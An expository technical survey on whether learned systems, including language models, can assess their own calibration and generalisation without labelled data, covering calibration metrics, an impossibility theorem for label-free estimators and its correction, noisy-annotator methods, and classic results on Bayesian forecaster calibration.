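# Can a learned system validate its own calibration and generalisation without external data?

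## Calibration, generalisation and what counts as external data

A learned system, such as an image classifier, a credit-scoring model or a large language model, is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to examples rather than from hand-written rules. It usually attaches a confidence to each answer, meaning a probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the system is right. Generalisation is how well its performance on the training examples carries over to the other inputs people use it on. People ordinarily check either property by gathering fresh inputs, getting the correct answers from another source and comparing them with the system's outputs. The question is how much of this external information a system could do without, relying only on its outputs, its weights (the fitted parameters), its training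 process and its training data.

People ask this question because correct answers, called labels, are often missing where the systems are in use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that report this obstacle. They write that labels in deployment "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". Corrective action removes a label when, for example, a bank refuses a loan and so never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Eight of the sources offer a remedy, mostly a substitute measure that needs no labels, but the review lists how far to trust these substitutes as an open problem.

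A monitor that relies on labels can fail simply because they arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a 2026 paper on testing classifiers before deployment, simulated a mental-health model that predicts whether a patient will eventually seek treatment. An alarm was set to go off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) fell by more than 5%. It went off soon after the decline began when labels arrived immediately, but never went off when they arrived a month late. The simulation covered only about 34 days, which partly explains this result, but real outcomes in this field can take longer than a month. In radar, labels may never arrive, because the true class of an echo is generally unobservable in operation, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). *Estimating Performance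 for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that takes over a model for reading MRI scans and may have different scanner settings and no expert to annotate its images.

Expert work is also expensive, even where it is available. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new test tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists attempting every task for comparison. That would take 3,200 hours and probably cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A system that could establish its own reliability would save this time and money.

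### Measuring calibration

Write X for an input, Y for its correct answer, Ŷ for the model's answer and P̂ for the model's confidence in it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. These percentages are taken over a whole population of inputs and their correct answers. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a population together, and no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

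For an image classifier, P̂ is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. For a language model, confidence can be measured in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead asks a model the same question many times, groups the replies that mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and takes the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another, so any claim about calibration has to specify the measure.

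Exact confidence values seldom repeat often enough to check one by one. The usual remedy is to sort answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the number of answers, n(b) the number in group b, acc(b) the fraction of that group that is correct, and conf(b) the group's average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, each group holds half the answers, and the ECE is 0.05.

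The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 had been correct, the model would be underconfident by 0.1 in that group and overconfident by 0.1 in the other, giving an ECE of 0.10. If all 200 answers were in one group, these errors would cancel, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero.

A low ECE also doesn't make a forecaster useful. Assigning a confidence of 0.7 to each of the original 200 answers, 140 of which are correct, reduces the ECE to zero, but the confidence then carries no information about which answers to trust. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the classic example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, another announces 50% every day, and both are calibrated.

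The Brier score tells these two apart. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with the outcome y counted as 1 for a correct answer (or rain) and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and the perfect weather forecaster scores 0 while the 50% forecaster scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A score is called a proper scoring rule if honest probabilities do best on average, as they do here. Log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to what happened, is also a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the forecaster who always says 0.7 shows.

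The same algebra, summed over groups of equal forecasts, splits the Brier score into what Foster and Hart call the calibration score (the average squared gap between forecast and frequency) and the refinement score (the average variance of outcomes within a group). In the example, the calibration score is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 and the refinement score is ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.20, for a total of 0.205. Correcting the confidence values can remove only the 0.005, because the rest depends on how well the model sorts its answers into more and less likely ones.

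That sorting ability is discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. For this reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for language models, whose stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. Here are the three measures for the 200 answers under three ways of assigning confidence:

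| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the model's own) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

Changing 0.9 to 0.8 is an improvement with no downside. Setting every confidence to 0.7 reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but the confidences can then no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Both changes required knowing how many answers were correct.

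Real methods show the same tension. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 worked answers from six language models. Even the best scores were unimpressive. Methods that read the text of the reasoning had the best AUROC, 0.672, methods that model its structure had the best ECE, 0.148, and no method was best on both.

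A network's calibration varies with its design and date. Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were clearly overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported families of networks that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Little calibration data has been published for current language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although most of the benchmarks in those reports already supply the correctness judgements needed to calculate them.

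### Generalisation and distribution shift

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when model f meets input x with correct answer y, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Two averages of this loss matter:

training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over the n training examples

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], over the population the examples came from

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's expected error and its training error. Anyone with the training data can compute the training error, but a model that has memorised its examples has zero training error and may still fail on everything else. The expected error is what matters, but computing it exactly would require the full joint distribution of inputs and answers, which nobody has.

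Even a small gap applies only to the population that produced the training data. A distribution shift occurs when later inputs come from a different process, and different kinds of shift have different effects. Suppose the example model moves to a setting with more hard questions, so that it gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and 150 at 0.6, with the same success rates as before. Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, while the ECE improves from 0.05 to 0.025. Suppose instead that the original mix of confidences stays the same but the link between inputs and correct answers changes, so that only 60 of the 100 answers at 0.9 are right. The ECE then triples from its original 0.05 to 0.15. The first change is visible in the model's outputs, but the second could leave them exactly as they were.

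### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another: whether a particular answer is right, whether the model's confidence is right on average, and whether either will hold on new kinds of input.

Someone deciding whether to act on a particular diagnosis needs to know whether that diagnosis is right. Good discrimination helps because it shows which answers most need checking. Calibration alone does not, because a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which answers are wrong. A model can also have an AUROC of 0.8 while its confidence is 20 percentage points too high throughout, so showing that confidence predicts which answers are correct does not show that the model is calibrated.

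*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) compares how well a language model's confidence tracks its accuracy with how well it tracks the size of its calibration error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.95 across three models. The correlation between confidence and calibration error was weaker, from 0.39 to 0.53, and not statistically significant for two of the three. These results show that the two relationships can differ, but Wang's summary that confidence is "uninformative" about calibration error is too strong for these three models, because the correlations are well above zero.

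New kinds of input are a separate problem because calibration and accuracy are both averages over a population. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their definition "depends crucially on the distribution". If a model has an ECE of 0.01 on one hospital's scans, we need a further argument to conclude that it will be as well calibrated on another hospital's.

### What a check may draw on

Checks differ mainly in the information they use. From least to most:

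1. The model's outputs and weights. An assessor can repeat a question, compare the replies or read the network's internal activity. None of this contains a correct answer, and Wang proves that outputs alone cannot settle how large the calibration error is.
2. Its labelled training data. Correct answers enter here, but training has already fitted the model to them, so success on them may be memory. Any conclusion has to allow for that.
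3. Held-out data, labelled examples from the same source that developers keep back from training. They give a direct estimate of accuracy and calibration for that source, and recalibration methods use them to correct the confidence values.
4. Unlabelled inputs from the new setting. These reveal how the inputs have changed. Getting from there to accuracy takes an assumption about the missing labels. The common one, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the chances of each correct answer given the input stay as they were and only the mix of inputs moves.
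5. A procedure that decides correctness, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. It can produce a label for any input within its range, familiar or new. Programming and mathematics are the favourable cases, since correctness there is easy to verify automatically, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* observes. Nothing comparable exists for most medical diagnoses.
6. Labelled data from the new setting. Within sampling error these answer the questions about accuracy and calibration there, until the setting changes again.

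The order is rough, because a check can use unlabelled inputs from a new hospital without any held-out data from the old one, and a thorough proof checker may be more useful than a small, badly labelled sample.

"External" is a matter of degree. A classifier trained on a million annotated scans already carries a great deal of outside information in its weights, but it lacks labels that were not used to train it. Held-out examples may come from the same files and annotators as the training set, and they are informative only because someone kept them out of training. Unlabelled inputs come from outside but contain no answers. A software test needs no data set, but it depends on someone's decision about what the program should do.

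Labels also vary in how independent they are of the model they test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring scheme for medical imaging in which a language model extracts stand-in diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and warns that this adds uncertainty. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5-nano, to grade the open-ended answers in their benchmark. If the grader and the model under test share a misconception, the shared error counts as a correct answer, a problem that labels from biopsies don't have.

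Every check discussed below has a place on this scale, but its name is a poor guide to where. Li and colleagues adjust a model's confidence using labelled validation images from one hospital, then estimate its accuracy at a new hospital from unlabelled images alone. The second step sounds like self-assessment, but it relies on the adjustment still being roughly right at the new hospital.

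## Why a model's outputs alone cannot show whether it is calibrated

### Two worlds with the same outputs

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions about tax rules, each with 90% confidence. If 900 of the answers are correct, the model is calibrated on these questions and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If legislators rewrote some of the rules after the model's training ended, so that only 600 of the same answers are correct, the ECE is 0.3.

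Nothing about the model differs between these two worlds. It has the same weights and the same training data, and it gives the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence. An assessor who has no correct answers therefore sees exactly the same thing in both worlds, and any procedure for estimating the ECE must return the same number, v, in both. The two possible errors satisfy

|v − 0| + |v − 0.3| ≥ 0.3,

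so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. Choosing v = 0.15 achieves this minimum, but the assessor could have chosen it without looking at a single output. A randomised procedure does no better, because its estimates have the same distribution in both worlds and the inequality then holds for the average errors.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. The assessor can ask another million questions, sample each reply a thousand times or buy a larger computer, and the observations will still match. Labels do help, and quickly. If the assessor looks up the correct answers to 20 randomly chosen questions, about 18 of the model's answers should be right in the calibrated world and about 12 in the overconfident one. A rule of declaring the model calibrated when at least 16 are right gives the wrong verdict only about 4% of the time in the calibrated world and 5% in the other. (Smaller calibration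 errors take far more labels to detect.)

The argument depends on the assessor being unable to work out the correct answers. It doesn't apply to the product of 317 and 48, which is the same in every world, because anyone with a calculator can compute it and use the result as the label.

### The general theorem

Wang turns the two-worlds argument into a theorem about every label-free estimator. Write η(p) for the fraction of answers at confidence p that are correct, and Δ(p) = η(p) − p for the calibration gap at that confidence. The ECE is the average size of this gap. Wang considers gaps that vary smoothly, meaning that a change in confidence alters the gap by at most L times as much. The assessor may use the inputs x, the confidences, and any further signal g(x, θ) computed from an input and the model's weights θ. For every estimate V built from this material,

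worst-case expected |V − ECE| ≥ min(L, 1) / 2.

When L is 1 or more, the bound is 1/2. The number of queries doesn't appear in it.

Since g can be any function, the theorem covers most of the ways people have models assess themselves. One is self-consistency, which means sampling several replies to a question and treating agreement as a sign of correctness. The replies depend only on the question, the weights and some random numbers, so a model that has learned an outdated tax rule may repeat it every time. Grading the model against its own answers is more obviously circular. Wang writes that this always gives an ECE of zero, which is true only if the model's confidence is always 1. With a confidence of 0.9, the tax model would appear to be right every time and have an ECE of 0.1 in both worlds.

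A separate result covers an assessor who has some fresh labels and also knows the model's weights, architecture and training data. This extra knowledge does not remove the sampling error that comes with a limited number of labels, unless it narrows down the possible shapes of the gap. Wang attributes this to calibration depending on the world as well as on the model. The proof assumes, however, that the extra knowledge reveals nothing about the fresh labels beyond what the confidences already reveal. This is reasonable for training logs or network diagrams, but labelled training data can violate it. If the training set contains some of the test questions with their correct answers, the assessor can look them up.

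Wang states that the corollary about a second model acting as judge holds regardless of the judge's capability, because the judge is given only questions and answers, which are identical in both worlds. This is right for a judge trained before the tax rules changed, which may well approve the outdated answers. But the weights of a judge trained on the new rules carry information about which world is the actual one, so that judge can provide labels, though imperfect ones. How far to trust them depends on the judge's accuracy, and the same argument shows that nobody can establish that accuracy from the judge's outputs alone.

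### Correcting the proof

The theorem's conclusion is sound, but its proof uses a world that cannot exist. Wang compares a calibrated world, where Δ is 0, with one where Δ equals min(L, 1) at every confidence. When L is at least 1, accuracy in the second world exceeds confidence by 100 percentage points, so answers given with 90% confidence would have to be right 190% of the time. The longer proof in the appendix places the gap near confidence 1 − ε, where ε is the model's error rate, but accuracy there can exceed confidence by at most ε.

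The proof works if the gap goes the other way, since accuracy can always fall to zero. Compare the calibrated world, where η(p) = p, with a world where every answer is wrong, so that η(p) = 0. The gap in the latter is −p, which satisfies the smoothness condition whenever L is at least 1, and its average size is the model's mean confidence. The outputs are again identical, so

worst-case expected |V − ECE| ≥ (mean confidence) / 2.

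The corrected bound is half the mean confidence, which is 0.45 for the tax model. The three models that Wang tested on MMLU had mean confidences of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, so their bounds range from 0.48 to 0.495. Wang's figure of 1/2 is therefore almost right for very confident models, but this pair of worlds gives a bound of only 0.3 for a model with a mean confidence of 0.6. If none of a model's confidences is below 0.5, the corrected bound is also the best possible. The ECE then can't exceed the mean confidence, so an assessor who estimates the ECE as half the mean confidence is never off by more than the bound.

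Smoothness matters less than Wang's formula suggests, because a constant gap satisfies the smoothness assumption even when L is 0. If a model's confidence never drops below 0.8, the gap could be −0.8 everywhere, and the worst-case error is at least 0.4 however smooth the assessor assumes the gap to be.

Wang also claims that for any δ up to the theorem's limit, every label-free estimator is off by at least δ/2 in some world whose ECE is exactly δ. This is too strong, because an estimator that always returns 0.3 is exactly right in every world where the ECE is 0.3. The proof shows only that the estimator is off by at least δ/2 either in a world with ECE δ or in the calibrated world.

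### What the experiments add

Wang looked for signs of the same limit in real models by comparing three models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The MMLU correlations between confidence and calibration error come from this comparison. For each run, Wang grouped the answers by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the size of its calibration gap. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 89% in another, and its appendix lists ten correlations, eight of them non-significant. Confidence did correlate with accuracy in the runs Wang checked. Wang concludes that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration error.

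Non-significant results from so few data points are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each correlation uses one point per confidence group, not one per question, and on MMLU the models answered 77% to 92% of questions with confidence above 0.99, so few groups contained many answers. The published p-values are consistent with samples of three to nine groups. In an exact test at the usual 5% level, a rank correlation across nine groups has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. With five groups the correlation must be perfect, and with three no result can be significant. These tests would usually have missed a moderate relationship. Wang replies that the same data were sufficient to detect the link between confidence and accuracy, but data sufficient to detect a strong relationship may not be sufficient to detect a weaker one.

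The two significant results are odd. One is a correlation of −0.92 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, meaning that groups with higher confidence had smaller gaps. Wang attributes the significant cases to extreme miscalibration, with an ECE above 0.6, but no model's ECE on HellaSwag was above 0.17. The other is a correlation of +1.00 from a run in which Llama-4-Maverick got all 701 of its WinoGrande questions wrong. Each question has two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. A scoring fault seems more likely than such consistent failure. When every answer is wrong, as in the always-wrong world from the corrected proof, each group's gap equals its confidence, so the correlation has to be 1.

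The theorem implies nothing about these correlations. Even a strong one would not contradict it, because Wang needed labels to calculate the correlations and nobody could have discovered them from the outputs alone. A correlation of zero would not show that the outputs are useless either. If a model is overconfident by exactly 10 points at every confidence level, its confidence does not correlate with the gap, but anyone who knew of this pattern from earlier versions could correct it by subtracting 10 points.

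### Assumptions that rule worlds out

That last case suggests the main reply to the theorem, which is that its bound is a worst case over every world the outputs permit, including one where a model with 96% average confidence is wrong about everything. Few assessors would consider that world plausible for a model that resembles earlier, tested ones. An assessor who can exclude every world where the ECE lies outside the range from a to b can estimate it as the midpoint, with an error of at most (b − a)/2. For example, if every previous version of a model was overconfident by between 8 and 12 points, and the new version is like them in this respect, an estimate of 0.10 is within 0.02 of the truth without any new labels.

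This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the outputs can't be used to detect whether the assumption is wrong. The same applies to an assessor who assigns probabilities to the worlds instead of excluding some. Someone who thinks the calibrated tax world is 95% likely can estimate the ECE as 0 and expect to be off by only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 on average, provided that 95% is a good estimate.

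Knowing the general shape of the gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough to determine the ECE. Suppose an assessor knows that accuracy equals confidence minus some constant c, but does not know the size of c. A modest number of labels will give a good estimate of c, but without any labels the ECE remains unknown.

A trusted model can take the place of a known range. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct an overconfident or underconfident model using a second model that is less accurate but assumed to be calibrated. In the paper's example, the models forecast whether investments will double in value. The first model forecasts 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the rest, which averages 40%. The trusted model forecasts 50% for every investment. If the trusted model is calibrated, half of the investments double, so forecasts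 that average 40% can't be calibrated. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to raise both of the first model's forecasts by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. This improves its Brier score by exactly 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two groups.

Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists if and only if the two models cannot both be calibrated. The guarantee applies only to the score and does not determine the calibration error. If 20% of the investments in the low-forecast group and 80% of those in the high-forecast group double, the corrected forecasts have an ECE of 0. If all the investments in the low-forecast group double and none of the others do, the ECE is 0.8. The trusted model could be perfectly calibrated in either case.

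Justifying trust in the reference model is harder. Kong and colleagues correct the calibration of an instruction-tuned language model by using its base model, trained only to predict text, as the reference. The correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in their tests, but the references themselves had ECEs from 0.02 to 0.13 in the main results. The method's guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows, and that error can't be measured from the outputs alone. Kong and colleagues recommend the method only where prior knowledge or a small labelled sample supports the choice of reference.

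Kong and colleagues also tried a reference that needs no such support. They shuffled the options of each multiple-choice question and assigned every option the same probability. This reference is calibrated by design, because shuffling makes the correct answer equally likely to be in any position. It reduced the ECE much less than the base model did. The assumption behind it is very safe, but it rules out few possibilities for which answers are correct.

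When inputs come from a new setting, a method must again either allow for the worst case or make assumptions. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labels from the new setting or assumptions about it, a method that guarantees its set of candidate answers will include the correct one must in the worst case return nearly every possible answer. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) avoids this kind of result by assuming that only the proportions of the classes change, while examples of each class look the same as before. For example, an outbreak might make a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

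### Several unreliable judges

Someone assessing a model without reliable labels may still have unreliable ones from several sources, such as crowd workers or other models. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) study what such labels can show about a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes.

One annotator of unknown accuracy is not enough to determine a model's expected calibration error (ECE). For example, a model's forecasts z might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the annotator answering yes with frequency 0.35 + 0.3z at each forecast. If the annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the true frequency is 0.25 + 0.5z and the ECE is 0.125. If the annotator is wrong 10% of the time, the true frequency is 0.3125 + 0.375z and the ECE is about 0.156. The forecasts and the annotator's answers look the same in both cases.

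Three annotators can be enough to determine a model's calibration error if their errors are independent given the true answer. Their yes-or-no responses form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and two error rates for each annotator. The annotators' agreement beyond chance then determines the error rates, and therefore the calibration error. Someone must also specify that at least one annotator says yes more often when the true answer is yes, because the data would fit equally well if all the true answers were reversed and good annotators became bad ones.

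In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, with 8,000 examples, the estimated ECE was off by less than 0.014 on average. Hanada and Futami also used real images labelled by several people, where independence was not guaranteed. Adjusting a classifier to match the average human response reduced its ECE against those responses from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased its ECE against the reference labels. Their corrected method lowered the ECE against the reference labels.

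With seven numbers and seven unknowns, no data is left to test the independence assumption. Hanada and Futami make the same point about a version with two annotators and six unknowns. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, and for panels of language models there is evidence against it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper on such panels, found that the judges' errors were so strongly correlated that the best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote. It also cites a 2025 proof that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

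Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test identifies perfectly. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates of accuracy, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises researchers to use knowledge of how the tests work, such as whether two of them measure the same biomarker, to decide which tests share errors.

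Measuring a judge's error rates on a labelled sample avoids having to assume independence. However, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another, because a judge's errors can depend on the records it reads. It recommends correcting the judge's verdicts only where the labelled sample covers the new agent, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

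## Why a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, however badly the forecaster's beliefs fit the world. An assessor who has no correct answers needs assumptions to judge calibration, and the forecaster's own beliefs cannot usefully supply them, because they lead to the same verdict whatever the facts are.

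A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. In Dawid's setting, such a forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over every possible sequence of future events, and updates it by Bayes' rule as events occur. For example, the forecast of rain for tomorrow is the prior's probability of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened up to today.

### Dawid's theorem

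Let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the forecast from the day before. Pick any rule for selecting days, such as "days with a forecast near 30%", "Tuesdays" or "days after rain". The only restriction is that the decision to include a day must use information available the day before. (Without it, a critic could select only the days that turned out dry and make any forecaster look bad.) Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster's prior gives probability one to the following:

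(average of yᵢ) − (average of pᵢ) → 0, over the selected days.

For the days with a forecast near 30%, this means that it rains on about 30% of them.

The proof rests on the forecast errors, eᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ. By the forecaster's own lights the chance of rain is pᵢ, so the expected error given the past is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)(−pᵢ) = 0.

Errors on different days are also uncorrelated, because the forecaster already knows the earlier error when making the later forecast and still expects the later error to average zero. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n). After 10,000 selected days, the forecaster expects a typical gap of no more than half a percentage point.

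This shows that a large gap is improbable after many days. To show that the gap tends to zero with probability one, Dawid divides the nth selected error by n and keeps a running total. The variance of this total never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. The total is a martingale, because each step has mean zero given the past, and a martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the selected errors tends to zero.

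The proof uses no facts about the weather, only expectations under the forecaster's own prior, so the theorem covers foolish priors as well as sensible ones. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore certain of being calibrated. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) concludes that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is equally sure of being calibrated.

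### A bad record that changes nothing

Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Over 100 days, the temperature exceeds the median 80 times. According to the forecaster, the temperature had probability ½ of exceeding the median each day, whatever had happened before, like a fair coin landing heads. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is less than one in a billion, so anyone else would conclude that the medians were too low.

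The forecaster can raise the medians in response to the warm weather, and may already have done so. But whatever median they name for day 101 after considering the whole record, they must again give probability ½ to the temperature exceeding it. So they can never conclude that the medians they finally announce tend to be too low.

For the same reason, a coherent forecaster can't correct their own forecasts in the usual way. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, a listener can treat "30%" as meaning 20%. A forecaster who did this would be giving the same event two probabilities based on the same information. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent."

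A forecaster may never be able to detect a fault in their own model. For example, a forecaster might assume that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the other days, and initially consider all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If rain actually follows a rainy day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time, then half of all days are rainy, the forecasts settle near 50%, and overall they are calibrated. On days after rain, however, they are 30 points too low. The forecaster's prior gives probability zero to a lasting difference of this kind, so the forecaster will continue to rule it out however many days they observe.

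Dawid thought the theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Many Bayesians accept some form of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which says not to give probability zero to anything that might really happen. Dawid makes an exception for events like a dart hitting one exactly specified point, which a person can safely ignore. But real forecasters are miscalibrated all the time, so they can't safely ignore that possibility. The theory was supposed to describe rational belief, yet it requires forecasters to be certain that they will be calibrated, which no sensible forecaster is.

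Dawid's remedy was to treat one's own prior as provisional and to modify or replace it if its forecasting record is poor, as a hospital might do with a statistical system for diagnosis. This breaks the rules of coherence, and Dawid admitted that it might not improve the forecasts.

Kadane was less troubled, arguing that nobody could state a complete prior, since that would mean anticipating every future discovery and how it would change the forecasts. He also argued that no finite record can contradict the theorem, because it concerns a limit. The first point is fair as a description of people. The second is weaker, because the same calculation also applies to finite records. By the variance bound above, a coherent forecaster must give a probability of at most 1% to a gap of 5 percentage points or more over 10,000 selected days.

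### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid left open the possibility of a prior that would be calibrated on every possible sequence of events, but thought its existence "doubtful, although not impossible". Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Whatever the prior, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast x, so that it rains with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. No forecast then equals the chance of rain it produces. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

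Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler version, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Even a forecaster who knew this rule would always be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, because a forecast below 50% guarantees snow and any other forecast rules it out.

Belot proves that sequences on which the forecaster isn't calibrated are typical in one mathematical sense, even though real weather doesn't respond to forecasts. This sense can be explained with a game in which two players take turns forever, each extending a weather record by any finite run of snowy and snowless days. The builder wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting sequence, and the spoiler wants to prevent it. Topologists call a set of sequences "meagre", or negligible, if the spoiler can always keep the result out of it, and they call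 a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

The spoiler always wins by making it snow, on each turn, exactly when the forecast is below 50%, until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days reaches 25 points. If a group's average error starts at zero, doubling its number of days is enough. The builder can bring the errors back down, but the spoiler can raise them again on the next turn, so they never settle at zero in both groups. Because there are only countably many computer programs, a typical sequence makes every computable forecasting method miscalibrated.

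Sequences that are typical in this sense can together have probability zero. A typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, because a spoiler can add a very long run of heads on one turn and of tails on the next. Yet a fair coin has probability one of settling at 50% heads. Replying to an earlier result by Mark Schervish, Dawid made the related point that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences that defeat all computable forecasters. But this defends the forecasters by relying on their own priors, and the dispute is about whether anyone should trust those priors so completely. Belot's proof does show that any good record, however long, has continuations on which the forecaster fails.

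### Random forecasts and the role of outcomes

Oakes's argument works only if the weather can depend on the forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence, even one that an adversary picks day by day, as long as the adversary cannot see each day's forecast before choosing that day's outcome. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after it appeared as a technical report.

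To see how randomness helps, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 45% and 55%. The adversary would like snow on the 45% days and none on the 55% days but can't tell them apart, so it snows on about the same share of days in both groups. If that share is half, each forecast is off by only 5 points. If the adversary makes it snow more often, the forecaster sees this in the record and raises both forecasts.

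To prove the general result, Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including any random element in it. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error. Chance variation adds at most ½√(N/T) on average after T days, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. The expected error is therefore at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1 point after a million.

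The forecaster doesn't need to know the adversary's strategy. The game is finite and both players can randomise, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good enough reply to each of the adversary's strategies, then it has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them.

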